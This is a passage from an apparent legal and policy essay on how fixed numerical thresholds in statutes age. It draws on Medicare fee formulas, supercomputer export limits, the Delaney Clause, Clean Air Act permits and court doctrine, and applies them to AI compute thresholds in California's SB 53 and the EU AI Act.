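This gives 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 19% in the fourth. The actual scheduled cuts were close to these figures, at about 5% for 2007, 10% for 2008 and 21% for 2010, and they reached 27% for 2012. Congress passed 17 temporary overrides by the usual count, some lasting only a month or two. In June 2010 it missed a deadline, and Medicare briefly began to process claims at the reduced rate before Congress restored the fees retroactively.

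The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended replacing the formula long before, in 2001. The main obstacle was the way Congress counts costs. The Congressional Budget Office has to assume that current law will take effect, so its projections included savings from cuts that hardly anyone in Congress intended to allow. Repealing the formula counted as new spending equal to all of those savings. A short override had a far lower estimated cost, but each one widened the gap between actual fees and the fees the formula called for, which tended to raise the estimated cost of repeal.

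Health spending slowed for reasons that had little to do with Congress, and in early 2013 the Budget Office cut its estimate of the cost of a ten-year freeze on fees from about $245 billion to about $140 billion. In 2014 committee leaders from both parties agreed on a replacement but not on how to pay for it. In April 2015 Congress repealed the formula by large majorities and left most of the cost unfunded.

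The conversion factor was about $36 when Congress repealed the formula, lower than in 2001 even before adjusting for inflation, so the threat of large cuts probably helped legislators keep increases small. But if the purpose was to keep total spending on target, the formula failed, because higher volumes made up for the low fees.

Congress then made another forecast in the 2015 law, which set increases of half a percent a year until 2019 and none from 2020 to 2025. These figures suited a period of low inflation. Prices rose sharply from 2021, and Congress has passed temporary increases for most years since then, partly to offset cuts from a separate rule that requires changes to the fee schedule to be budget-neutral.

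### Why one forecast could be corrected

Both laws included a correction, but they treated past errors differently. When cellulosic output fell short, EPA lowered that year's requirement, and refiners did not have to make up the missing gallons later. Under the Medicare formula, doctors owed all spending above the target, so a mistaken premise about the growth of care created a debt that rose every year. By 2010 the formula required a cut that Congress would not accept, because it was large enough that doctors might have stopped taking Medicare patients.

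The laws also differed in who had to act. The statute both allowed and required EPA to lower a volume by its own rule. Medicare's administrators had no such power, so any relief needed a vote in Congress. EPA's discretion led to litigation, delay and a reset that came when the schedule was nearly over, but refiners did not have to buy billions of gallons of fuel that had not been produced.

### What this implies for a schedule of AI thresholds

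Neither law dealt with AI, so applying their lessons to AI thresholds is an inference. Lawmakers could write expected progress into a compute threshold, for example by raising it each year as training runs grow or lowering it as methods improve. The forecasts for either schedule are poor. A threshold of 10^25 operations that had risen fivefold a year since 2023 would already be above every publicly known model. A threshold lowered to match yearly efficiency gains, which Ho puts at anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold, would be divided by between 8 and 125,000 after three years.

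A long schedule of this kind would probably fail as the cellulosic volumes did. Judging by the biofuel record, it is better for an agency to forecast the number a year or two ahead and then replace it. The agency should keep its forecast separate from its aims. If it wants a safety margin, it can add one openly after making its best estimate, which would avoid the fault the D.C. Circuit found in 2013. A corrected threshold should be based on current facts, with no adjustment for past errors.

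In the fuel program, refiners sued when a volume was too high and biofuel producers sued when it was too low, so errors in both directions were challenged in court. A compute threshold for AI that rises too fast would draw no such challenge, for the same reason that few people objected to the higher merger threshold. Lawmakers who want a rising schedule could make each increase conditional on a published finding that the forecast still holds. If the agency published no finding, the old threshold would stay in force, and the developers it covered would have good reason to demand a review.

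## What happens when technology outruns a technical limit?

Computers improved faster than officials could revise US controls on exporting them, whereas Congress's biofuel schedule failed because a technology developed more slowly than lawmakers expected. The export controls are the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI laws, since they were also based on a count of operations. The government raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002 and then had to replace the operations count with a different measure.

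### Measuring a supercomputer

A fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon, so the United States has long required companies to get a license before selling one to countries such as China and Russia. Officials decided which computers needed a license by their composite theoretical performance, stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated this figure from the machine's design, and it depended mostly on the clock rate of the processors. It measured speed, unlike the training compute used in AI laws, which is a total number of operations.

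In the early 1990s the threshold was 195 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that only a few supercomputers existed then and that American companies made almost all of them. The threshold therefore rested on the premises that a computer above it could help a foreign military and that the buyer could not easily get one elsewhere.

The government raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and in 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporting a computer to these countries required a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. Officials struggled to enforce the distinction. A Russian nuclear weapons center reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and a Chinese military research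 institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong.

### The number Congress wrote

Reports of this kind led Congress to set a numerical threshold in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998. President Clinton signed it in November 1997 despite two veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the sale needed a license.

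The President could raise the number, but only after sending Congress a report on the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new number took effect 180 days later. The table shows how the thresholds for the third tier rose, in MTOPS. Its dates and figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

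| Announced | License, civilian buyer | License, military buyer | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | None yet |
| November 1997 (the new law) | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000, from February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from late February 2001 |
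| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000, from March 20, 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 |

The waiting period was too long for the pace of the industry. The notice threshold rose to 28,000 in late February 2001, six months after Clinton announced the change. By then he had already announced a further increase to 85,000, so the 28,000 threshold lasted about three weeks. Congress had cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000.

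Ordinary computers soon passed the early thresholds. In early 2001 a personal computer with Intel's new Pentium 4 processor was rated at about 4,000 MTOPS, twice the threshold Congress had set three years earlier. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000. If the government had not raised the thresholds, it would have been reviewing sales of ordinary office computers.

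The Commerce Department said it aimed to set the threshold just above what a risky buyer could get from sellers outside the United States. It chose 28,000 MTOPS, for example, because manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. Each increase thus depended on a short-term forecast of what companies would sell.

### Did the government justify the increases?

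The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reviewed the increases and repeatedly found the reasoning inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) traced the 1996 increase to a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that nobody could control such computers any longer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new threshold. Westin (2001) told a Senate committee in *Export Controls* that when the threshold rose to 85,000, computers below it could handle all but four of the 194 uses the government had identified by then.

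Westin, a GAO official, also described what the government lost when it set the notice and license thresholds at the same level. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters filed 3,764 notices about sales below the license threshold. Commerce asked for a license application in 204 cases, and 165 of those did not lead to a license. The lower threshold, which required only a notice, had let officials find the few sales that worried them. A compute threshold is meant to work as a similar first filter.

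The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest support. The administration expected ten companies to sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors in early 2002, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was making them that May. The forecast came from the computer industry, whose lobby had requested the increase, and Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for an independent assessment. Companies also had little trade at stake. In 2001 they applied for 16 licenses at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved all but one.

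The Commerce and State Departments defended the increase on grounds that did not depend on the forecast. Anyone could link many small computers into a cluster, and by 2000 such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the 28,000 at which a single machine then needed a license. They argued that a country that could not buy a large computer would build a cluster instead. The GAO had called the controls ineffective for the same reason, but it replied that clusters were slower for some work and hard to run, and that raising the threshold spared foreign militaries those difficulties. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis also found that clusters did not match the machines US companies sold.

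The GAO was right that the reports did not meet the law's requirements, but later events supported the reports' substance. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were among the world's 500 fastest computers, and the government accepted that its threshold had to reflect this.

The two sides also relied on different premises. Computers above the old thresholds were no longer scarce but were still useful to weapons designers. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear program, and the license threshold was by then 85,000. Defense officials told the GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and their sense of what they could control, not on military uses. If the threshold had been based on military danger, it would have stayed low, and the government would have had to license a growing share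 of ordinary trade to little effect.

Congress's procedure did little to settle this. It required a report on "all" military uses, which Defense officials considered impossible to compile, but set no penalty for an incomplete one. Without a new law, nobody could block an increase on the grounds that the analysis was poor, and the new thresholds took effect after the waiting period each time.

### Replacing the measure

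By 2000 both the threshold and the measure behind it, MTOPS, were problems. MTOPS ignored how fast a computer moved data between its processors and memory, which matters as much as clock rate for many tasks. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed in bulk for video and sound, and so overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

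The law made MTOPS hard to replace. In 2001 most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, favored dropping controls on computers altogether. The United States answered that it could not support ending the use of MTOPS, partly because the 1998 act required the measure. As he left office, Clinton had asked for those provisions to be repealed, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep them.

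The change came in April 2006 by regulation, after Wassenaar members had agreed on a new formula and the President had reported to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the reasoning. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on long (64-bit) numbers and gives each processor a weight:

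adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The formula gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and suited much military work, and 0.3 to other kinds. The Bureau set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a license above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors needed one above 2.5 trillion. The formula separated rare machines from common ones, which a higher MTOPS threshold could not do.

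The GAO again found the justification incomplete. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), it calculated that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export on strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license. The new threshold also became outdated. A single Nvidia A100, released in 2020, performs about 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, enough to exceed it, and regulators have raised the threshold repeatedly.

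Some old thresholds remained in regulations and statutes. In 2006 the Bureau discovered that a rule on processing times still used a figure of 500 MTOPS, which officials had overlooked each time they raised the threshold. The U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers* still states the 1997 threshold in MTOPS, subject to any level the President has since set.

### Chips and model weights

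The controls on AI chips that the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 also needed a new measure, and much sooner. They covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 on the first and exactly 600 gigabytes per second on the second.

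Nvidia then sold China a version with the same processing power and a slower connection. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection-speed limit and added one on performance density, which is processing power divided by the area of the chip, so that sellers could not avoid the rule by supplying many smaller chips. The 2022 chip measure failed because Nvidia designed a product to fit just under it, whereas MTOPS had failed because the whole industry moved past it.

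In January 2025 Commerce tried a threshold that would move without a new rule. It required a license to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone could download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. In 2000 the GAO listed similar proposals from researchers for computers, which would have tied the MTOPS threshold to actual sales or to the list of the 500 fastest machines.

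Linking controls on closed models to the strength of open ones makes sense if the aim is to withhold what a rival cannot otherwise get. It also means that anyone who publishes a strong open model changes the law for everybody else's closed models, whether or not the capability is dangerous. The idea was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

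### When "none" became stricter

The Delaney Clause of 1958 set a threshold of zero for cancer-causing food additives, but a laboratory can report only that a substance is absent down to the smallest amount its instruments can detect.

Suppose a batch of biscuits contains five parts per billion of a carcinogenic additive. If chemists can detect no less than one part per million, they find nothing, and the biscuits stay on sale. Once their instruments can detect one part per billion, they find the additive, and the biscuits are illegal. The effective threshold has fallen a thousandfold without any change to the recipe or the statute.

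Better cancer testing also made the clause more restrictive. EPA had allowed residues of four pesticides in processed foods such as raisins and flour when it had no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it listed all four as carcinogens. The clause now seemed to forbid the residues, but EPA continued to allow them because it judged the risk trivial, or "de minimis".

In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected that exception. The judges found the wording clear. The clause says that no additive is safe if it is found to induce cancer, and the EPA accepted that appropriate tests had found that the additives in the case did. The history supported the same reading. Representative James Delaney proposed the ban partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite, in food. Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe level of a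 carcinogen. Agencies then read the clause strictly for thirty years while Congress reenacted it without objection.

EPA's best argument was that strict enforcement could increase risk. The same statute allowed a cancer-causing residue that was legal on a raw crop to remain in processed food, as long as processing did not concentrate it above the permitted level. Drying grapes into raisins could concentrate one pesticide but not another. The National Academy of Sciences suggested in a 1987 study that the clause might therefore ban a weak carcinogen and leave a stronger one on the market. The judges did not dispute this but held that neither they nor EPA could create a more sensible system: "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

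The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that the EPA would begin to revoke the permits. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman were already sponsoring a bill to replace the zero-risk standard with an allowed risk of one in a million.

The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 took pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. It also set one standard for raw and processed food. EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that total exposure to a pesticide will cause no harm, and for cancer it generally accepts a lifetime risk of about one in a million. If a better instrument finds a smaller trace, EPA can now estimate exposure more precisely without the finding creating a new violation.

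The clause still covers other additives, and a parallel one covers food colors. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said the process behind those cancers does not occur in people.

### Which failure do compute thresholds resemble?

Compute thresholds for AI have mostly had the same problems as the MTOPS limits on computer exports. Ordinary computers reached speeds that had been exceptional when the export limit was set, and dozens of AI models have now passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Buyers could also combine computers that needed no license into a system faster than any single machine the rules allowed. Similarly, AI developers can now use distillation or extra computation at the time of use to get a capability that once took a much larger training run.

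The comparison is weaker on the reason for raising the threshold. An export control is meant to deny something to a buyer, so it loses most of its purpose once the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Duties to test a model and report incidents still serve their purpose when the technology is widely available. Regulators have more reason to require testing of models that help people make biological weapons if fifty companies can train them than if only one can. Wide availability was a good argument for raising the MTOPS threshold, and it would be a good argument for raising a threshold on exporting model weights, but it is a poor argument for exempting a developer from safety duties.

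The two measures also behave differently when nobody changes the number. A computer rated at 4,000 MTOPS could do roughly the same work in 2001 as in 1997, so a fixed threshold covered about the same capability until a President raised it. But models trained with compute below a fixed threshold become more capable each year as training methods improve. The Delaney Clause is the closer parallel in this respect. Better instruments made that food law stricter without a vote in Congress, whereas a compute threshold becomes looser without a decision by any regulator.

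AI laws could also repeat the Delaney failure if they replaced compute thresholds with a rule covering any dangerous ability that tests detect. Testers keep finding ways to draw out abilities that earlier tests missed. A law that covered every model with any detectable ability to help build a weapon would cover more models each year, including some whose help was no better than a textbook's. The 1996 amendment suggests that lawmakers can avoid this by stating how much capability or risk is too much. Better tests would then give more accurate results without making the law stricter.

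## Can courts or agencies depart from a threshold whose premise has failed?

American agencies cannot change a clear number in a statute unless the statute gives them that power. For example, *Les v. Reilly* barred EPA from relaxing the Delaney Clause for pesticides on its own, and Congress did not relax it until four years later, in 1996. Many legislatures take longer, and some never act. A company can ask a court to strike down an outdated number, but courts seldom do so when the law regulates ordinary business.

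### The 100-ton threshold and greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially alter a major source of air pollution. A plant is a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. A source that could emit 100 tons a year also needs an operating permit. For conventional pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, these thresholds cover a fairly small group of large industrial plants, the group Congress meant to regulate.

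The statutory thresholds don't suit greenhouse gases, because sources emit them in quantities orders of magnitude greater than conventional pollutants. Even a large office building or hotel can exceed the threshold. The problem arose after the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Act's general definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. EPA limited emissions of those gases from new cars starting in January 2011, and concluded that this automatically brought factories and buildings under the permit programs. The table shows what EPA expected to happen if it applied the statutory thresholds.

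| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | More than $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering those permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would also have paid a total of $147 billion for operating permits, and ten-year delays in issuing construction permits would have become common.

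EPA responded with the Tailoring Rule of 2010, which set the threshold for greenhouse gases at 100,000 tons, up to 1,000 times the statutory number. EPA described this as a phase-in. The agency started with plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants, then added new sources above 100,000 tons in July 2011. It promised to consider a lower threshold later, though not below 50,000 tons, and in 2012 it decided to keep 100,000 until at least 2016.

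In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new thresholds. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that the Act had not forced EPA to count greenhouse gases under the permit provisions. For decades EPA had read "any air pollutant" in those provisions to mean only regulated pollutants, since nobody thought that a major emitter of steam needed a permit, and it could have left out greenhouse gases in the same way. The Court also found it unreasonable to include them, because doing so would have extended programs built for large plants to millions of small sources without clear authority from Congress. EPA itself had said that the result would be "unrecognizable to the Congress that designed" the programs.

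EPA argued that its higher thresholds made its interpretation workable. Scalia replied that agencies have discretion only where a statute is silent or ambiguous, and that a precise number is about as unambiguous as a statutory term can be. He wrote that the power to carry out a law does not include a power to revise clear terms that turn out not to work in practice, and that the need to rewrite the numbers should have alerted EPA that its interpretation was wrong.

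EPA also could not defend the rule as a decision about which violations to pursue. An agency short of resources "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". The difference mattered because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day. A small source above 250 tons could still have been sued even if EPA had promised not to act against it.

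EPA lost less than the opinion's language suggests. The Court allowed it to regulate greenhouse gases from plants that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the additional sources EPA wanted to cover produced about 3%.

The Court did not enforce the old numbers against small sources either. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* explains that the Court excluded greenhouse gases from the phrase "any air pollutant" because the thresholds do not work as intended for them. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, would have kept greenhouse gases in and read an exception for small emitters into "any source" instead. The justices disagreed about which phrase to narrow, but none of them would have required permits from six million sources.

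A regulator who cannot change a compute threshold may have similar discretion in interpreting the terms around it, especially what counts as training. Legislators can remove this discretion, as California's SB 53 does by expressly counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations.

### After *Loper Bright*

The Court decided *Utility Air* under the doctrine of *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had ordered some herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitor their catch, although the statute did not provide for such payments in that fishery. The lower courts had deferred to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts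 wrote that judges must instead decide for themselves what a statute means.

The end of *Chevron* deference affects how courts read the words around a number, but not a plain number itself, because *Chevron* never protected an agency that departed from one. Judges now look for the single best reading of a statute and treat its meaning as fixed at enactment, so an agency cannot argue that a term's meaning has changed because the technology has. They may still learn from an agency's view, especially where it draws on facts within the agency's expertise. But they find an interpretation most useful if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept it since, and an interpretation adopted to deal with changed facts meets neither condition.

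Congress could still write a compute threshold into a law and let an agency revise it. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts confirmed that a statute may expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, within constitutional limits on delegation. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that courts must then check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, a handbook edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), therefore overstates the ruling when it concludes that legislators can no longer leave the definitions in technology laws to agencies.

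An agency with that power can act on imperfect evidence. In a 1978 case about companies that owned both a newspaper and a broadcasting station, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Communications Commission's predictions did not need complete factual support in the record. An agency could therefore base a compute threshold on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress if it explained them. Under the D.C. Circuit's 2013 biofuel ruling, it also could not slant them.

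### When the facts behind a law cease to exist

Courts, unlike agencies, can hold a statute unconstitutional. In some American cases, courts have also accepted that a law that was valid when passed can later become invalid.

The leading example is a rent control case from Washington, D.C., where the government's wartime hiring had caused a sudden influx of people. In 1919 Congress created a commission to regulate rents there. The law was due to expire after two years, but Congress extended it twice, declaring in May 1922 that the emergency still existed. That August the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the building's new owners sued, arguing that the emergency had ended.

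In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may consider whether the facts behind a law still exist. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law which depends on an emergency or some other state of facts "may cease to operate" if the facts change. Courts should respect a legislature's declaration about present facts but need not ignore an obvious mistake, and a declaration about the future is "no more than prophecy". Holmes noted that the government had since cut its hiring and that builders were busy. If the only question had been whether the law was in force in 1924, he would have answered no. He sent the case back for a lower court to determine what conditions had been in 1922.

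The Court repeated the principle in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) but made it hard to use. A company had shipped Milnut, a blend of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil, in violation of the Filled Milk Act of 1923. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that a company may challenge a law by proving that the facts behind it have ceased to exist, or that its own product differs so much from the rest of the prohibited class that the reason for the ban does not apply. However, a judge may ask only whether "any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed" supports the law. If the matter is debatable, the legislature's choice stands. Congress had heard experts testify that filled milk harmed health and helped sellers deceive customers, so the company lost.

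A company must therefore disprove both the premise that lawmakers relied on and every other premise that could reasonably justify the law. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), which concerned the types of cable television systems that needed a franchise, the U.S. Supreme Court went further and held that legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". When a legislature has to draw a line somewhere, as it does in setting a numerical threshold, the line's exact position is "virtually unreviewable", because lawmakers must be free to approach a problem in stages.

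The same milk company eventually won. After losing again in the Supreme Court in 1944, it stopped selling across state lines and renamed both itself and its product Milnot. In *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), it persuaded a federal district court in Illinois that conditions had changed. Competitors were legally shipping imitation milk with much the same ingredients and appearance, some of it made from skim milk and vegetable oil. The judge found no rational reason to ban Milnot but allow the others, and he concluded that the market conditions and danger of confusion behind the Act had "long since ceased to exist". He noted that eleven states had abandoned their own filled milk laws, six of them because of court rulings, and that almost nobody knew of the dangers of cholesterol in animal fat when Congress passed the Act. In *Milnot Company v. Arkansas State Board of Health* (1975), another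 federal court decided that the Supreme Court's *Carolene* rulings had little value as precedents for judging an Arkansas law because circumstances had changed.

*Milnot* shows that an economic regulation can lose its basis, but it took 49 years, and the facts were unusually favorable. The government agreed that there was no factual dispute to try, the product was plainly wholesome, and nearly identical products were already on sale. In most companies' challenges, the government can still name at least one plausible reason for the law.

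### A formula from 1964

The Supreme Court was much less willing to accept old data in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, some states and counties needed federal approval, called preclearance, before they could change their election rules. According to a Supreme Court summary, the original formula covered those that had used a device such as a literacy test as of November 1964 and had voter registration or turnout below 50 percent in that year's presidential election. Congress later updated the formula with data from 1968 and 1972, but in 2006 it renewed preclearance for 25 years without updating the formula again.

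The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. The majority held that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs". Literacy tests had been illegal for decades, and the gap in registration between Black and white voters had largely closed. In Mississippi, registration among eligible Black residents rose from 6.7% in 1965 to 76.1% in 2004, slightly higher than among white residents. Congress had collected thousands of pages of newer evidence of discrimination, but the majority said it had not used that evidence to design the formula and had instead "re-enacted a formula based on 40-year-old facts".

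Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had two good reasons to continue preclearance, which would help complete the progress already made and prevent backsliding. Weighing those reasons, she argued, was a job for Congress. Because she took the improved figures as evidence that the law was working, she did not accept them as evidence that it was no longer needed. She compared ending preclearance to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet", a line Katyal quotes in *Overview of Shelby County v. Holder*.

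Her argument shows why it is hard to judge whether a premise has failed. A law can change the facts on which lawmakers based it, and data collected while the law is in force cannot show directly what would happen without it. The majority answered that Congress had selected the places by one set of facts and justified the burden by another, which was a narrower objection than a claim that discrimination had ended.

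*Shelby County* gives little help to an ordinary business challenging an outdated threshold. The majority demanded current evidence because the Act treated states unequally and intruded on their power over elections, and it regarded both as extraordinary. It did not apply the generous test from *Carolene*. The Court struck down the formula but could not write a new one, and Congress has not agreed on a replacement, so almost no state or county now needs preclearance.

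### Rules that judges made themselves

Judges have more freedom when the outdated rule is their own. The Sherman Act of 1890 broadly forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts have supplied most of the detail. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may never set a minimum price for shops that resell its products. Economists later showed that such agreements can benefit customers. For example, a minimum price can protect a shop that pays for trained staff from discounters who undercut it after customers have used its advice.

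*Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007) arose when a maker of women's accessories stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold its goods at a discount. The Court voted five to four to overrule its 1911 decision against minimum resale price agreements, so judges now weigh the effects of each agreement. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion treated the Sherman Act like common law, which judges are expected to adapt to new economic knowledge. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that little had changed. The economic arguments were decades old, and in 1975 Congress had ended an exemption that let states permit these agreements.

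Eight years later the Court took the opposite course in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015). Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string like Spider-Man's webs. Marvel agreed to pay him 3% of its sales with no end date, then learned of a 1964 precedent that bars royalties for using a patent after it expires. Economists had criticized the precedent because parties may have good reason to spread payments over a longer period.

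The Court kept the 1964 rule by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the rule interpreted the patent statute, that companies had relied on it in their contracts, and that Congress had considered changing it several times without doing so. She distinguished antitrust law because the Sherman Act, unlike the patent statute, gives judges unusual authority to shape the law. If the economics was wrong, she wrote, critics should take their case to Congress. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the 1964 decision had never really interpreted the statute and had rested on a discredited economic theory, and that the Court should correct the error as it had in *Leegin*.

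*Leegin* and *Kimble* therefore differ mostly in who made the rule. For the same reason, antitrust judges can adjust the occasional number they set themselves. In 1963 the Supreme Court presumed a merger unlawful because it would have given one bank at least 30% of its market, and later decisions made the presumption easier to rebut without any action by Congress. Judges have less control over a number enacted by a legislature than over either the price rule in *Leegin* or the royalty rule in *Kimble*.

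### Germany's duty to correct

German constitutional law addresses this problem by placing a duty on the legislature. A man who lived near Kalkar challenged the license for a planned fast breeder there, then a new type of nuclear reactor. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear law on which the license rested. It added that if unforeseeable developments decisively undermine the basis of a legislative decision, the constitution may oblige the legislature to review whether to keep that decision. The court also approved the law's requirement that safety precautions follow the current state of science and technology, because it thought a fixed standard in the statute would hold back both technical progress and the protection of citizens.

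The court applied the idea to an economic forecast in its *Co-determination* judgment of 1979. A 1976 law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although shareholders kept the deciding vote. Companies and employers' associations predicted that the boards would not be able to function. The court said its review of a forecast can range from a check for obvious errors to a close examination, depending on the subject, how well the legislature could judge the matter, and the importance of the rights involved. Here it asked whether lawmakers had used the information available and reached a tenable view, and found that they had. It added that the legislature would have to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong.

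This duty fills a gap in American doctrine, under which a court either keeps a law or strikes it down. But judges rarely enforce the duty. In a 1981 case about aircraft noise, the German court ruled against the residents who had complained, saying it would find a breach only if a once-sound law had clearly become untenable and the legislature had still done nothing.

The court has been stricter about voting thresholds. In 1979 it upheld a rule that denied seats in the European Parliament to German parties with less than 5% of the vote, which was meant to keep splinter parties from paralyzing the Parliament. In 2011 it struck down the rule because it found insufficient evidence that a few more small parties would stop the Parliament from working. It rejected a 3% replacement in 2014. As in *Shelby County*, the judges insisted on a current factual basis for the threshold because it limited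 political equality.

### What could an AI developer argue?

A company that has trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations would almost certainly lose if it relied on *Chastleton* to challenge the threshold in California's SB 53. It could argue that lawmakers expected only a few frontier models to reach that number, which many models will soon pass. But California needs only one conceivable reason to keep the number, and it has several, including that large training runs still tend to produce capable models and that a developer can calculate compute in advance. Under *Beach*, a court would hardly consider whether 10^27 might have been better.

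A stronger argument, modeled on *Milnot*, would be that rivals had reached the same capability below the threshold through distillation, so the law burdens only one of two equivalent products. But the Milnot company faced a ban, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. The danger of confusing filled milk with real milk had also disappeared by 1972, and a court is very unlikely to find that the risks from advanced AI have disappeared. *Carolene* allows a legislature to address one source of harm and leave others alone. A developer whose model used a great deal of compute but performs poorly could argue instead that the law's rationale doesn't apply to that model. California would answer that testing each claim would defeat the purpose of a simple number.

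The claim with the best prospects would be about speech, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and American courts examine some laws that compel speech much more strictly than economic regulation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. If a court applied the same strict test to SB 53, the state would have to show that the law fits its purpose closely. A threshold that no longer tracked dangerous models would weaken the state's case, though it would only support the speech claim and not be a separate ground for it. However, courts are more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce, and may treat SB 53's disclosures that way.

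A developer might do better to persuade the state's attorney general not to enforce the statute against it. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, so a decision not to enforce would protect the developer from those suits, whereas EPA's forbearance could not protect small polluters from private lawsuits. The protection would last only as long as the attorney general's policy, and the developer's duties would remain law.

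Unlike American law, Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the developer present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, about 4% of the compute behind Grok 4, may well be far behind the advanced models the Act targets. A developer with good test results showing this has a reasonable chance of success, and a much better chance than if it challenged the threshold itself.

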